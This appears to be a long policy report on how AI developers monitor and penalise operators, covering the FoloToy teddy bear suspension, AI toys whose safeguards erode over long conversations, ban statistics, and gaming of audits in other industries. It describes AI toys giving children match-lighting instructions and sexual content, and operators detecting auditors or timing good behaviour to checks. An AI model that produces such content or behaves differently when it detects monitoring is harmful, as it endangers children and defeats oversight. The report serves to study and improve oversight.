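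The teams also differed on which rules to check. Shen and colleagues left out legal, financial and health advice because they found OpenAI's rules on it unclear. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* lists a chatbot named "Anti-Communist GPT" as a violation because of its political topic, while Shen and colleagues looked for political lobbying. A chatbot could do well in either of these two main surveys and still fail a third, *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, by Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues. It examined privacy in 5,286 chatbots that sent data to outside services and found that only about 15% of the relevant privacy policies fully disclosed the personal data involved.

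Estimating the store's true violation rate would require a random sample of its chatbots. OpenAI has the complete list and could test such a sample without breaking its own terms.

### What has changed since the surveys

Nobody seems to have repeated either survey in 2026. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review from March 2026, still uses GPTracker to describe misuse in the store. The surveys' results concern GPT-4, GPT-4o and policies that OpenAI has since rewritten. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, even business customers lost GPT-4o in their custom chatbots after 3 April 2026. A newer model might refuse to write the essay, or might write a better one, so the 58.7% shouldn't guide decisions about current deployments. The methods and the attribution problem are still relevant.

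OpenAI is retiring the store's chatbots and replacing them with plugins, which add an operator's instructions, files and connected apps to ordinary ChatGPT. Personal accounts can no longer publish new chatbots. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, though some organisations will keep theirs until February. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) notes that operators will often have to rebuild custom connections to outside services using supported methods. This could give OpenAI another chance to check these connections, which were one of the features that aided the misuse of chatbots in 2024.

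enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reviews plugins before listing them in its directory, and that it won't accept every submission. But an operator can also send people the plugin as a file, which they load themselves. If the homework helper's owner emailed his plugin to every school in town instead of listing it, a survey of the directory would miss it.

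## Enforcement on record: monitoring, suspensions and mistakes

If the homework helper's owner emailed a plugin to schools, a survey of OpenAI's directory would miss it, but OpenAI would still process every question the children typed. Developers do much of their checking by monitoring this kind of traffic, but they mostly act on it in private, so the public record consists of a few totals and some cases that reached the press. In the best-documented case, a consumer group found the problem by talking to a teddy bear it had bought.

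### How developers monitor traffic

Monitoring begins with automated classifiers, the simplest of which recognise only already catalogued material. Anthropic, for example, compares images users upload with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and runs a machine-learning classifier to look for new ones. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Fingerprint matching produced 12,614 of them and the classifier 2,018.

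A catalogue is less useful for written questions, because people can phrase the same dangerous request in thousands of ways. Developers therefore depend on classifiers that judge meaning, and these make more mistakes. A single flag is weak evidence against an operator, so the developer adds up the flags on each account. According to an older version of Anthropic's help page *Trust and Safety Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers depended on thresholds of violations across the customer's entire account.

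Whether a threshold is a number of flags or a percentage of questions matters a lot to operators. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand, and the homework helper handles 50,000 questions a week, so it collects about 50 false flags. If the threshold is 20 flags a week, its owner will get a warning every week even if nobody misuses the app, while a new competitor with 1,000 questions could pass on 15 dangerous ones without a warning. If the threshold is 1% of questions, the helper's false flags won't trigger a warning, but one user could send 400 dangerous requests in a week without triggering one either.

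OpenAI encourages the use of scrambled user identifiers, which help with both problems. Fifty flags spread over fifty children look like errors, whereas 400 flags on one identifier suggest a person the operator should block.

Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups so small that they might identify someone and arranges the rest under broader topics, which staff can browse instead of reading people's chats.

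Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Clio also showed that the ordinary classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

This kind of grouping could reveal something about an operator's audience. If the homework helper's owner had registered it as a tool for adults, thousands of conversations about fractions and spelling tests would be good evidence that children were using it, though any single conversation could have come from a parent. But Anthropic's published study used conversations from its own consumer app, so it is weaker evidence of how well the method works on operators' traffic. The method also needs stored conversations, which zero-retention customers don't provide.

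### What ban counts can and can't show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table compares that period with two earlier ones, using figures from Anthropic's report for late 2025 and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
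|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, fewer than in the previous six months, so the number of bans didn't grow steadily.

The latest total averages about 44 bans a minute. Spending five minutes on each would have taken roughly 950 people working full-time, so software probably made most of these decisions. Human reviewers may have set the rules, checked samples or approved bans in bulk.

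The published counts only allow an estimate of Anthropic's mistaken bans to within a factor of about thirty. Successful appeals overturned 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%, but about 96% of banned accounts never appealed, and some of their users may have been innocent people who opened another account instead. If the people who appealed were typical, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. That is probably much too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal.

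The success rate tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewers may have become more generous, or the company may have begun banning a different mix of accounts. Many bans have nothing to do with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban, along with breaches of the terms of service and repeated violations of the usage policy.

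Anthropic doesn't break its total down by reason or by type of account. A student with a free account and a company serving 100,000 schoolchildren each count as one. One person can also account for thousands of bans, as in the July 2026 campaign to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. The total would be about the same whether Anthropic had banned 50 operators or 50,000.

The counts also don't show how many violators Anthropic missed. A rise in bans could come from better detection or from more abuse, and a developer that caught all of 1,000 violators would report the same number as one that caught 1,000 of 10,000. To estimate the share of violators it catches, Anthropic would need to check a random sample of accounts that its systems hadn't flagged.

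The appeal form requires the user to log in with the banned account. If the homework helper reaches Claude through a router and Anthropic bans the router's account, the helper's owner can't file the appeal himself and has to rely on the router's operator to do it.

### The FoloToy case

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four talking toys for the consumer group PIRG. The makers marketed the toys for children aged 3 to 12 but mostly built them on the same technology as chatbots for adults. The researchers found that some makers had added safeguards, which varied in quality and sometimes failed completely.

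The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025). It explained step by step how to light a match, in the voice of a kindly parent. It also discussed sexual fetishes at length and brought up some that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

PIRG released the report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* reports that OpenAI confirmed the suspension on a Friday, apparently the day after the report came out. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), published on 20 November, dates the suspension to earlier that week.

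In its brief statement, OpenAI mentioned policy violations but no earlier warning or alert. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help ensure that its services aren't used to harm minors, so the classifiers may have missed Kumma's conversations, or flagged them without anyone acting. The match-lighting instructions would have been easy to miss, because the same text would be harmless to an adult going camping. The sexual conversations should have been easier to catch if the system instructions mentioned a child's toy.

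FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN on 19 November that the audit was under way. Nine days later, FoloToy put Kumma back on sale, citing "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules".

That announcement describes FoloToy checking its own work. It doesn't say how many questions the company asked, how long the conversations lasted or how many answers failed. OpenAI hadn't cleared the bear. In March 2026, when the bear had been back on the market for three months, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

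FoloToy, meanwhile, was claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* considers several explanations. FoloToy might have been advertising a model it didn't use, or it might have opened a new account under another name. It might have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, though then it wasn't offering GPT-5.1. Or it might have bought access through an intermediary or a cloud provider, where OpenAI might not recognise it.

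OpenAI's statement about the suspended account could be true in all four cases. It would settle the matter only if OpenAI had also searched its other traffic for FoloToy's bear, for instance by looking for the bear's system instructions. The statistical tests that researchers developed for hosts might offer another clue by comparing the bear's answers with those of GPT-5.1, but they would be less reliable here because the toy adds its own instructions and converts the text to speech.

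PIRG tested Kumma again for its November 2026 report and found that it had improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. This is the best evidence that FoloToy fixed something, because PIRG had no stake in the result. But the new test came a year after the bear returned to sale, so it can't show that the bear was safe in December 2025. It also doesn't show whether a better model, a better filter or the fear of another suspension caused the improvement.

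### What a retest would have to cover

The November 2026 tests also show that a quick safety review could easily pass a dangerous toy. PIRG tested seven AI toys that year. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, at first treated the user as a child but stopped doing so in longer conversations. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that, under extended questioning, the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Both toys eventually had sexually explicit conversations with the researchers.

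Asking single questions would reveal nothing wrong with either toy. Ruling out a 1% failure rate requires about 300 tests, which would take 200 hours if each were a 40-minute spoken conversation. A developer could test much faster by sending text directly to the model with the toy's instructions, but it would then be testing the copy supplied by the maker, which might differ from the instructions the toy uses.

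The panda also remembered earlier conversations, even a month later, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. Earlier tests would therefore affect later ones unless the tester started each test with a new toy or a cleared memory. At home, a teenager could wear down the safeguards, and they would still be weakened when a four-year-old played with the toy the next day.

Kumma's improvement suggests that bad publicity and losing a supplier can change an operator's behaviour. The bunny is a counterexample, because PIRG had found similar faults in it the year before.

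In November 2026, shops acted where AI developers hadn't. After PIRG shared its findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys it had flagged. More than 150 organisations and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

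Shops can see a product's packaging and advertised age range, which a developer reading traffic can't. But Amazon's removals also included toys from Miko, whose robot PIRG had just praised for letting parents switch off its chatbot. If that robot was among them, its maker got the same penalty as the makers of the panda and the bunny. Removing a whole category protects children quickly, but it does little to reward a company that has fixed its toy. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, and Fairplay's Rachel Franz urged Amazon to make sure manufacturers weren't finding loopholes in how they listed their products.

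### PIRG's test of developer sign-up

PIRG had already tested how easily a company like FoloToy could get access to a model. For its March 2026 report, it applied for accounts as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. A reviewer could easily have guessed from the name that the applicant planned to make AI toys.

| Company | What it asked, as Landymore reports it |
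|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | Basic details such as an email address and credit card number, with "no substantive vetting questions" |
| Anthropic | How the applicant would use the models, and whether the product was for minors |

PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

Anyone can repeat PIRG's test, so it is strong evidence about the sign-up forms. It is weaker evidence about the companies' enforcement as a whole, because a simulated bear that talks only to researchers generates little traffic. A developer might have noticed a real toy with 10,000 users. The test also doesn't show what Anthropic does with the answers it collects. If a toy maker falsely answered "no" to the question about minors, Anthropic would need other evidence to discover the lie.

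Even so, the question is useful and takes little effort to ask. PIRG's R.J. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children. The company could then audit those deployments more often.

Google forbids operators to use its Gemini interface in products for under-18s but does not ask them whether they comply. PIRG found at least five AI toys whose makers claimed to use Gemini, though some makers may have been exaggerating, as FoloToy may have been. Google could have found the same advertisements with an ordinary web search, then checked which of the companies had accounts.

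OpenAI replied to PIRG that minors deserve strong protection, that its rules apply to every operator using its interface, and that it acts against operators once it has determined that they broke its policies. This doesn't contradict PIRG's finding, because OpenAI was describing what happens after sign-up. OpenAI had previously said that toy makers are responsible for keeping children away from unsuitable content. That division of work is reasonable if the developer knows who the toy makers are. According to da Costa, PIRG found more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's models. FoloToy is the only toy maker that OpenAI is publicly known to have suspended.

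### Mistakes and contested motives

Developers also suspend people by mistake. OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts in June 2026, and Anthropic's 42,000 successful appeals suggest that it makes many such mistakes. A wrongful ban is a nuisance for someone using a chatbot at home, but if the homework helper's owner is suspended on the evening before exams, every child who uses the app loses it too. A successful appeal the following week would come too late to help them prepare. Anthropic says only that it replies to appeals as soon as it can.

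A developer could limit this damage by imposing penalties faster when waiting could do more harm. If a classifier flags an app as possibly giving out weapon instructions, stopping it at once is sensible. If the evidence is a rise in borderline questions, the developer could slow the app down while a person reviews the case.

Anthropic also briefly suspended the creator of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. A short suspension may mean that the appeals process works well, or that well-known people get faster attention because they can complain to a large audience. A developer could address that concern by publishing how long ordinary operators wait for a decision.

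Enforcement is harder to judge when the developer and the customer are competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX also owns the maker of the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. A developer in this position may legitimately worry about security, because a competitor that owns a large customer could learn from the answers that customer buys. The developer also stands to gain if the customer's users switch to its own coding tool. Both motives would lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which one mattered.

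OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. A developer that keeps a scorecard should record a shutoff prompted by a change of ownership as a commercial decision, not a failed audit. Otherwise other operators may conclude that good conduct won't protect them, which weakens their reason to comply, as false alarms do.

### What prompts action, and how quickly

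The table compares the FoloToy case with three others. The times run from the event in the second column.

| Case | What prompted action | Time until action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy, 2025 | PIRG's published tests | About a week or less | Suspension |
| Misused chatbots in the GPT Store, 2024 | A list from researchers | 73% gone within two weeks | Removal |
| Campaign to extract OpenAI's models' reasoning, 2026 | A surge in suspicious requests | Four days | Shutdown |
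| AI toys on Amazon, 2026 | PIRG's tests and a public letter | Within ten days of the letter | Removal of listings |

Outsiders prompted three of the four responses. The exception was the extraction campaign, where the evidence was in the traffic and OpenAI was the likely victim. This pattern is consistent with the limits of monitoring, since a developer can count unusual requests far more easily than it can detect that a customer has put its model in a teddy bear.

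The response times look good partly because they are measured from when somebody presented the evidence. By then, the extraction campaign and many of the GPT Store chatbots had been running for weeks or months. For a child with a Kumma bear, the relevant time began when the child started using it.

None of the four cases shows a developer or shop moving step by step from a warning to a harsher penalty. OpenRouter's treatment of its hosts is still the clearest example of graded penalties. FoloToy's conduct was serious enough to justify immediate suspension, so its case doesn't show that OpenAI skips warnings for lesser faults.

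Landymore asked whether OpenAI would cut off Mattel, which had announced a partnership with it, as willingly as it had cut off FoloToy, a small company in Singapore. A developer may find some customers too valuable to suspend, and FoloToy probably wasn't one of them. Mattel had become less enthusiastic about the partnership by December 2025, according to The National (2025).

### Why reported cases are a biased sample

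All these patterns come from cases that became public, which are unlikely to be typical. For example, a developer might penalise 1,000 operators in a year. It privately warns 900 of them, who fix the fault, and removes a feature from another 90. None of these operators publicises the penalty. The developer suspends the last ten after a consumer group catches them and the cases make the news. Someone who relied on news reports would conclude that the developer acts only under public pressure and always suspends operators, although 99% of its cases involved neither public pressure nor suspension.

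The bias can also make enforcement look better than it is. Violators that nobody catches don't appear in the record, and complaints that a developer ignored appear only if the person who complained goes to a journalist. PIRG tests toys every year before Christmas because unsafe toys worry parents. Nobody is known to run an annual test of tax advisers or debt collectors built on the same models, so the lack of scandals about them is poor evidence that they behave well.

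Press coverage will overrepresent wrongful suspensions, because an innocent operator has good reason to complain in public, while a guilty one usually prefers that its customers not find out. A developer that keeps its evidence confidential can't easily correct the impression that mistakes are more common than they are.

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing separate figures for operators. They could report how many operators received each penalty, whether monitoring or a complaint prompted it, how long it took, and who checked the fix before access resumed. Anthropic already counts bans and appeals every six months, so it would mainly need to separate out the ones involving operators.

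## Gaming measured in other industries

Even complete enforcement figures would include only the violations that somebody caught. To measure gaming, a researcher needs two measurements of the same operator's conduct, one when it expects a check and one when it doesn't. Studies of AI deployments rarely have both. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, saw how chatbots in the GPT Store answered strangers, but not how the same chatbots had behaved for OpenAI's reviewers. Researchers who study cars, factories and air quality have gotten both, using road tests, surprise visits and satellites.

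### Recognising the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected signs like these, it switched the pollution controls fully on, but on the road it turned them down. In its September 2015 accusation against the company, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

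Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier by fitting portable instruments to three cars and driving them. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggests the instruments weren't at fault. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) lists this among the rare studies that compare independent measurements with a regulator's own.

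Testing three cars was enough because Volkswagen had installed similar software in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Similarly, an auditor who catches the homework helper treating testers differently learns something relevant to every child who uses it, but nothing about other operators' apps.

Volkswagen also recalled cars in late 2014, saying it had fixed the problem. California's regulator tested the recalled cars on the road as well as in the laboratory, and found that they still emitted too much pollution. The cars would have passed again if the regulator had only repeated the standard test. A developer that retests an operator after a repair should likewise use questions and accounts that the operator hasn't seen.

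The remedy that worked was testing the cars in ordinary use. Researchers recommend the same approach for hosts that try to detect audits. An auditor of the homework helper would hold long, misspelled conversations from accounts that look like children's.

An AI operator can hide gaming more easily than Volkswagen could. Volkswagen's software ran in cars that anyone could buy and examine, but an app's filter runs on the operator's server, where the operator can change it between two requests or delete it before an inspection.

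A developer that runs the model may keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, whereas the EPA had no record of what each car emitted on ordinary journeys. If the homework helper's owner sends stricter system instructions for accounts he suspects belong to auditors, the logs will contain both versions of the instructions. But they won't record any filtering he does after the answers leave the developer.

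### Behaving well only when watched

A polluter that knows the date of a test can game it without having to detect when it is being tested. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine-particle pollution below national limits. A county that fails has to impose stricter rules on its factories, and can eventually lose federal approval for highway projects. Many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance.

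Zou used satellite data to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. The satellite measures how much particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight, and it covers the whole country whether or not a monitor is running. He compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013.

| Monitoring schedule | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% |
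| Every sixth day, after a month above the annual limit | More than 7% |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Every day | No detectable gap on the same calendar |
| Every sixth day, after the monitor had closed | No detectable gap on the old calendar |

Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. Zou also found no gap around monitors for other hazardous pollutants. Those monitors mostly followed the same calendar, but the pollutants they measured had no regulatory limits. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run and barely changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitoring days rather than moving them to other days.

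The gap was largest after a bad month, when the county was most at risk of breaking the limit. Zou suspected that local governments helped coordinate the cuts, because they see the monthly readings and factories usually don't. He found some direct evidence in the public alerts that ask people to drive less and save energy on days with bad air. Local agencies were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts he studied, but it shows how the body that faces the penalty can help others behave well when monitoring takes place.

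An intermediary such as a router could likewise warn its customers before a test, and it would have a reason to if the developer suspends routers whose overall results are poor. Zou similarly worries that if random dates are chosen a year in advance, local polluters might still find out what they are. A developer should therefore choose its test dates at short notice and keep them from both the intermediary and the apps behind it.

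The homework helper could also change its behaviour far more easily than a factory. Zou found large gaps more often in counties with many makers of wood products, which run at about 60% of capacity and so can reschedule production. Power plants often run day and night, so stopping for one day in six would be expensive. An app that already has a working filter can switch it on for a day at almost no cost. The gap between its tested and ordinary behaviour could therefore be much wider than 1.6%.

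This also makes Zou's remedy less promising for AI. Doubling the number of monitored days was associated with a much smaller gap, perhaps because regular interruptions are a nuisance for a factory. Such interruptions would cause little difficulty for an app. The EPA also often uses the more frequent schedules in dirtier places, so part of the difference may have other causes. And Zou still detected a gap with monitoring every third day at sites far from any daily monitor.

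Continuous monitoring should carry over to AI deployments better than periodic monitoring. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of air pollution monitors in China, found that real-time monitoring increased enforcement against local firms, improved its targeting and reduced total pollution. A developer that reads all of an operator's traffic also monitors continuously, so the operator can't behave well only on monitored days. But the developer still needs occasional visits to check the sign-up page, which its logs don't cover.

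#### Missing records

Monitoring can also fail because the party being monitored controls the equipment. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for American air monitors that stopped working when high pollution was expected. One in Jersey City, New Jersey, took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. The paper tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

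Amazon's scorecards for the independent firms that deliver its parcels had a similar weakness. These firms are perhaps the closest parallel to AI operators, because they are separate businesses that depend on a much larger company and must meet its standards. Amazon rated them on safety and deliveries, and based part of the safety rating on Mentor, a phone app that scored each driver's speeding and braking. In May 2021 Motherboard, part of the news site Vice, reported that some firms had told drivers to switch Mentor off, or to use it for only about two hours of a shift, so that they could drive faster without lowering the score. The report relied on drivers' accounts and messages, so it can't show how common this was.

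A perfect score from two hours of a ten-hour shift covers only a fifth of the driver's day. Amazon could have found the missing hours by comparing Mentor's records with its own delivery records. It was also starting to install cameras that record throughout the journey, which should close the gap as daily air monitoring does. The 2021 reports don't measure whether the cameras made driving safer.

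A developer could make the same comparison. If the homework helper's owner has to keep his own records of conversations about self-harm, the developer can compare the number he recorded with the number that passed through its model. Random recording failures should be unrelated to the quality of the answers, so if his records are missing mostly on the days with the worst answers, the developer should treat the gap as grounds for an audit. The developer can't make this comparison for a host that runs open weights.

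#### Approval as a single watched day

A developer that reviews an app only before launch doesn't see how the app behaves afterward. Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of review on Amazon's Alexa assistant by submitting 234 voice apps, called skills, that they had written to break Amazon's rules. Amazon eventually certified all 234, some after a resubmission.

Because the researchers knew that every skill violated the rules, they could measure how often the review failed, which the GPT Store surveys couldn't do. Their result also shows that allowing repeated attempts weakens a review. If a review catches a bad app half the time and each attempt is independent, an operator who can submit the app four times has a 94% chance of approval. A developer should therefore keep a record of rejections and look harder at an app that has already failed twice.

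Cheng and colleagues measured the fault but did not measure a remedy. On Alexa, an operator could also change a skill's answers after certification, because the answers came from the operator's own server. A developer that supplies the model through its own interface has a better chance of noticing such a change, because it receives the system instructions with every request. It could automatically order a new review whenever those instructions change substantially.

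### Neglecting what isn't scored

Economists' multitask model predicts that people will neglect whatever nobody measures or rewards. Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles is a partial test of this prediction. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners couldn't see the scores, and a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its score did. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after each inspection, with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Most restaurants soon had to display the card in the window.

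In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. After allowing for two changes in the scoring rules, they estimated that compulsory grade cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Diners also began to respond to the grades. A restaurant with an A earned 5.7% more than before the cards, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. One with a B gained about 0.7%, and one with a C lost about 1%.

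A restaurant with 90 points got the same A card as one with 100, so the card gave it no reason to improve further. After the cards were introduced, the distribution of scores developed a tall spike at exactly 90. Some restaurants may have aimed for that number, but Jin and Leslie thought it much more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation or two when a restaurant was just short of an A.

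The higher scores might have reflected generous inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records. They estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited this result in support of such grades in 61% of the debates it identified about introducing them.

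Ho and colleagues then found that the apparent effect of the restaurant grade cards on hospital admissions didn't hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and saw that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling before the cards. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California, and it was fading around the time the county introduced the cards. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their restaurant grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

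Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They showed that admissions had still fallen compared with the rest of California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Those neighbouring counties are the better comparison because they had the same outbreak. The 20% figure is therefore poor evidence that grade cards prevented illness. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

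Later grading schemes had problems with the scores themselves. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places, focusing on San Diego and New York. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found that public grading had inflated grades in San Diego and that New York's inspectors scored restaurants inconsistently. If nearly every restaurant has an A, diners can't use the grades to choose between them.

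Publishing a score has thus been shown to reduce neglect, but the measured benefit is mostly a higher score. If a developer gave the same badge to every app that scored 95% on risky questions, the homework helper's owner would have little reason to go from 95% to 99%, though that improvement would spare four in five of the children who now get bad answers. Publishing the exact score would preserve some reward for improving, but it would also encourage customers to read meaning into differences that are due to chance.

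A developer could also look for a spike in scores just above its pass mark. If software marks the answers, leniency toward an owner who scores 94% wouldn't explain the spike. Owners might instead be stopping work as soon as they pass, or repeating the test until they pass by luck. Los Angeles limited repeat attempts by letting a restaurant request only one extra inspection a year, for $161. A developer could do the same, or average all the attempts instead of keeping the best one.

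The developer's logs would be most useful for checking whether children are safer. Los Angeles had to infer the condition of its kitchens from hospital admissions, which also depended on the outbreak and on what people ate at home. A developer can take a random sample of ordinary conversations from before and after an app earned its badge, remove the dates and have someone grade them. If the test score rose by ten points and the conversations didn't improve, the app's owner was probably preparing for the test.

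### Pressure on a dependent auditor

The inspectors in Los Angeles seem to have rounded up the restaurants' scores even though they didn't work for the restaurants. An auditor has a much stronger reason to be lenient when the audited business pays the bill. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who risked losing the client by being strict. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state regulator.

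Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system produced largely worthless reports. They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

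Many auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Inventing a figure just below the limit saved money and was unlikely to attract attention. The rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and provided for disqualifying anyone who filed a false report, but these measures did not prevent false reporting.

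The engineers checked these auditors' readings near the end of a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the regulator on 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had engineers recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

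The table shows the share of particle readings that fell suspiciously close to the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the reformed system still reported too many convenient numbers, but far fewer than auditors in the unreformed system. Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly in the reformed one, where plants were assigned to them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors.

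The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants outside the reform, where they hadn't expected rechecks. In theory the changes also depend on one another, since a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one however often the regulator rechecks.

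A developer that required outside audits could copy all of these measures. It could charge each operator a standard fee, choose the auditor itself, and have a different auditor repeat one audit in five without warning. It would have to judge each auditor on many rechecks, because two honest audits of the same app can disagree by chance. If the developer has logs, the second auditor can grade the same answers as the first, which removes most of this variation. The engineers in Gujarat couldn't recheck the same smoke that the first auditor had measured, because it was gone by the time they arrived.

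But rechecking the same answers would find only an auditor's false marks. If the homework helper had recognised the auditor and behaved well, both auditors would honestly give it a high score, so the second audit also needs some new conversations. A developer that audits its own customers has a conflict of interest, because it may lose customers over a bad result. It should let outsiders recheck a share of its verdicts.

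An operator can still win over an auditor that someone else assigned. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studied Chinese cities where the authorities had assigned a firm to run the air monitoring stations. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics. Some cities later gave the firm other contracts, and air pollution there dropped noticeably around the time they signed. A developer could forbid its auditors to sell anything else to the operators they audit and require them to disclose later contracts, though it would be harder to stop an auditor from hoping for a job with an operator.

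More honest audits also led some plants in Gujarat to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

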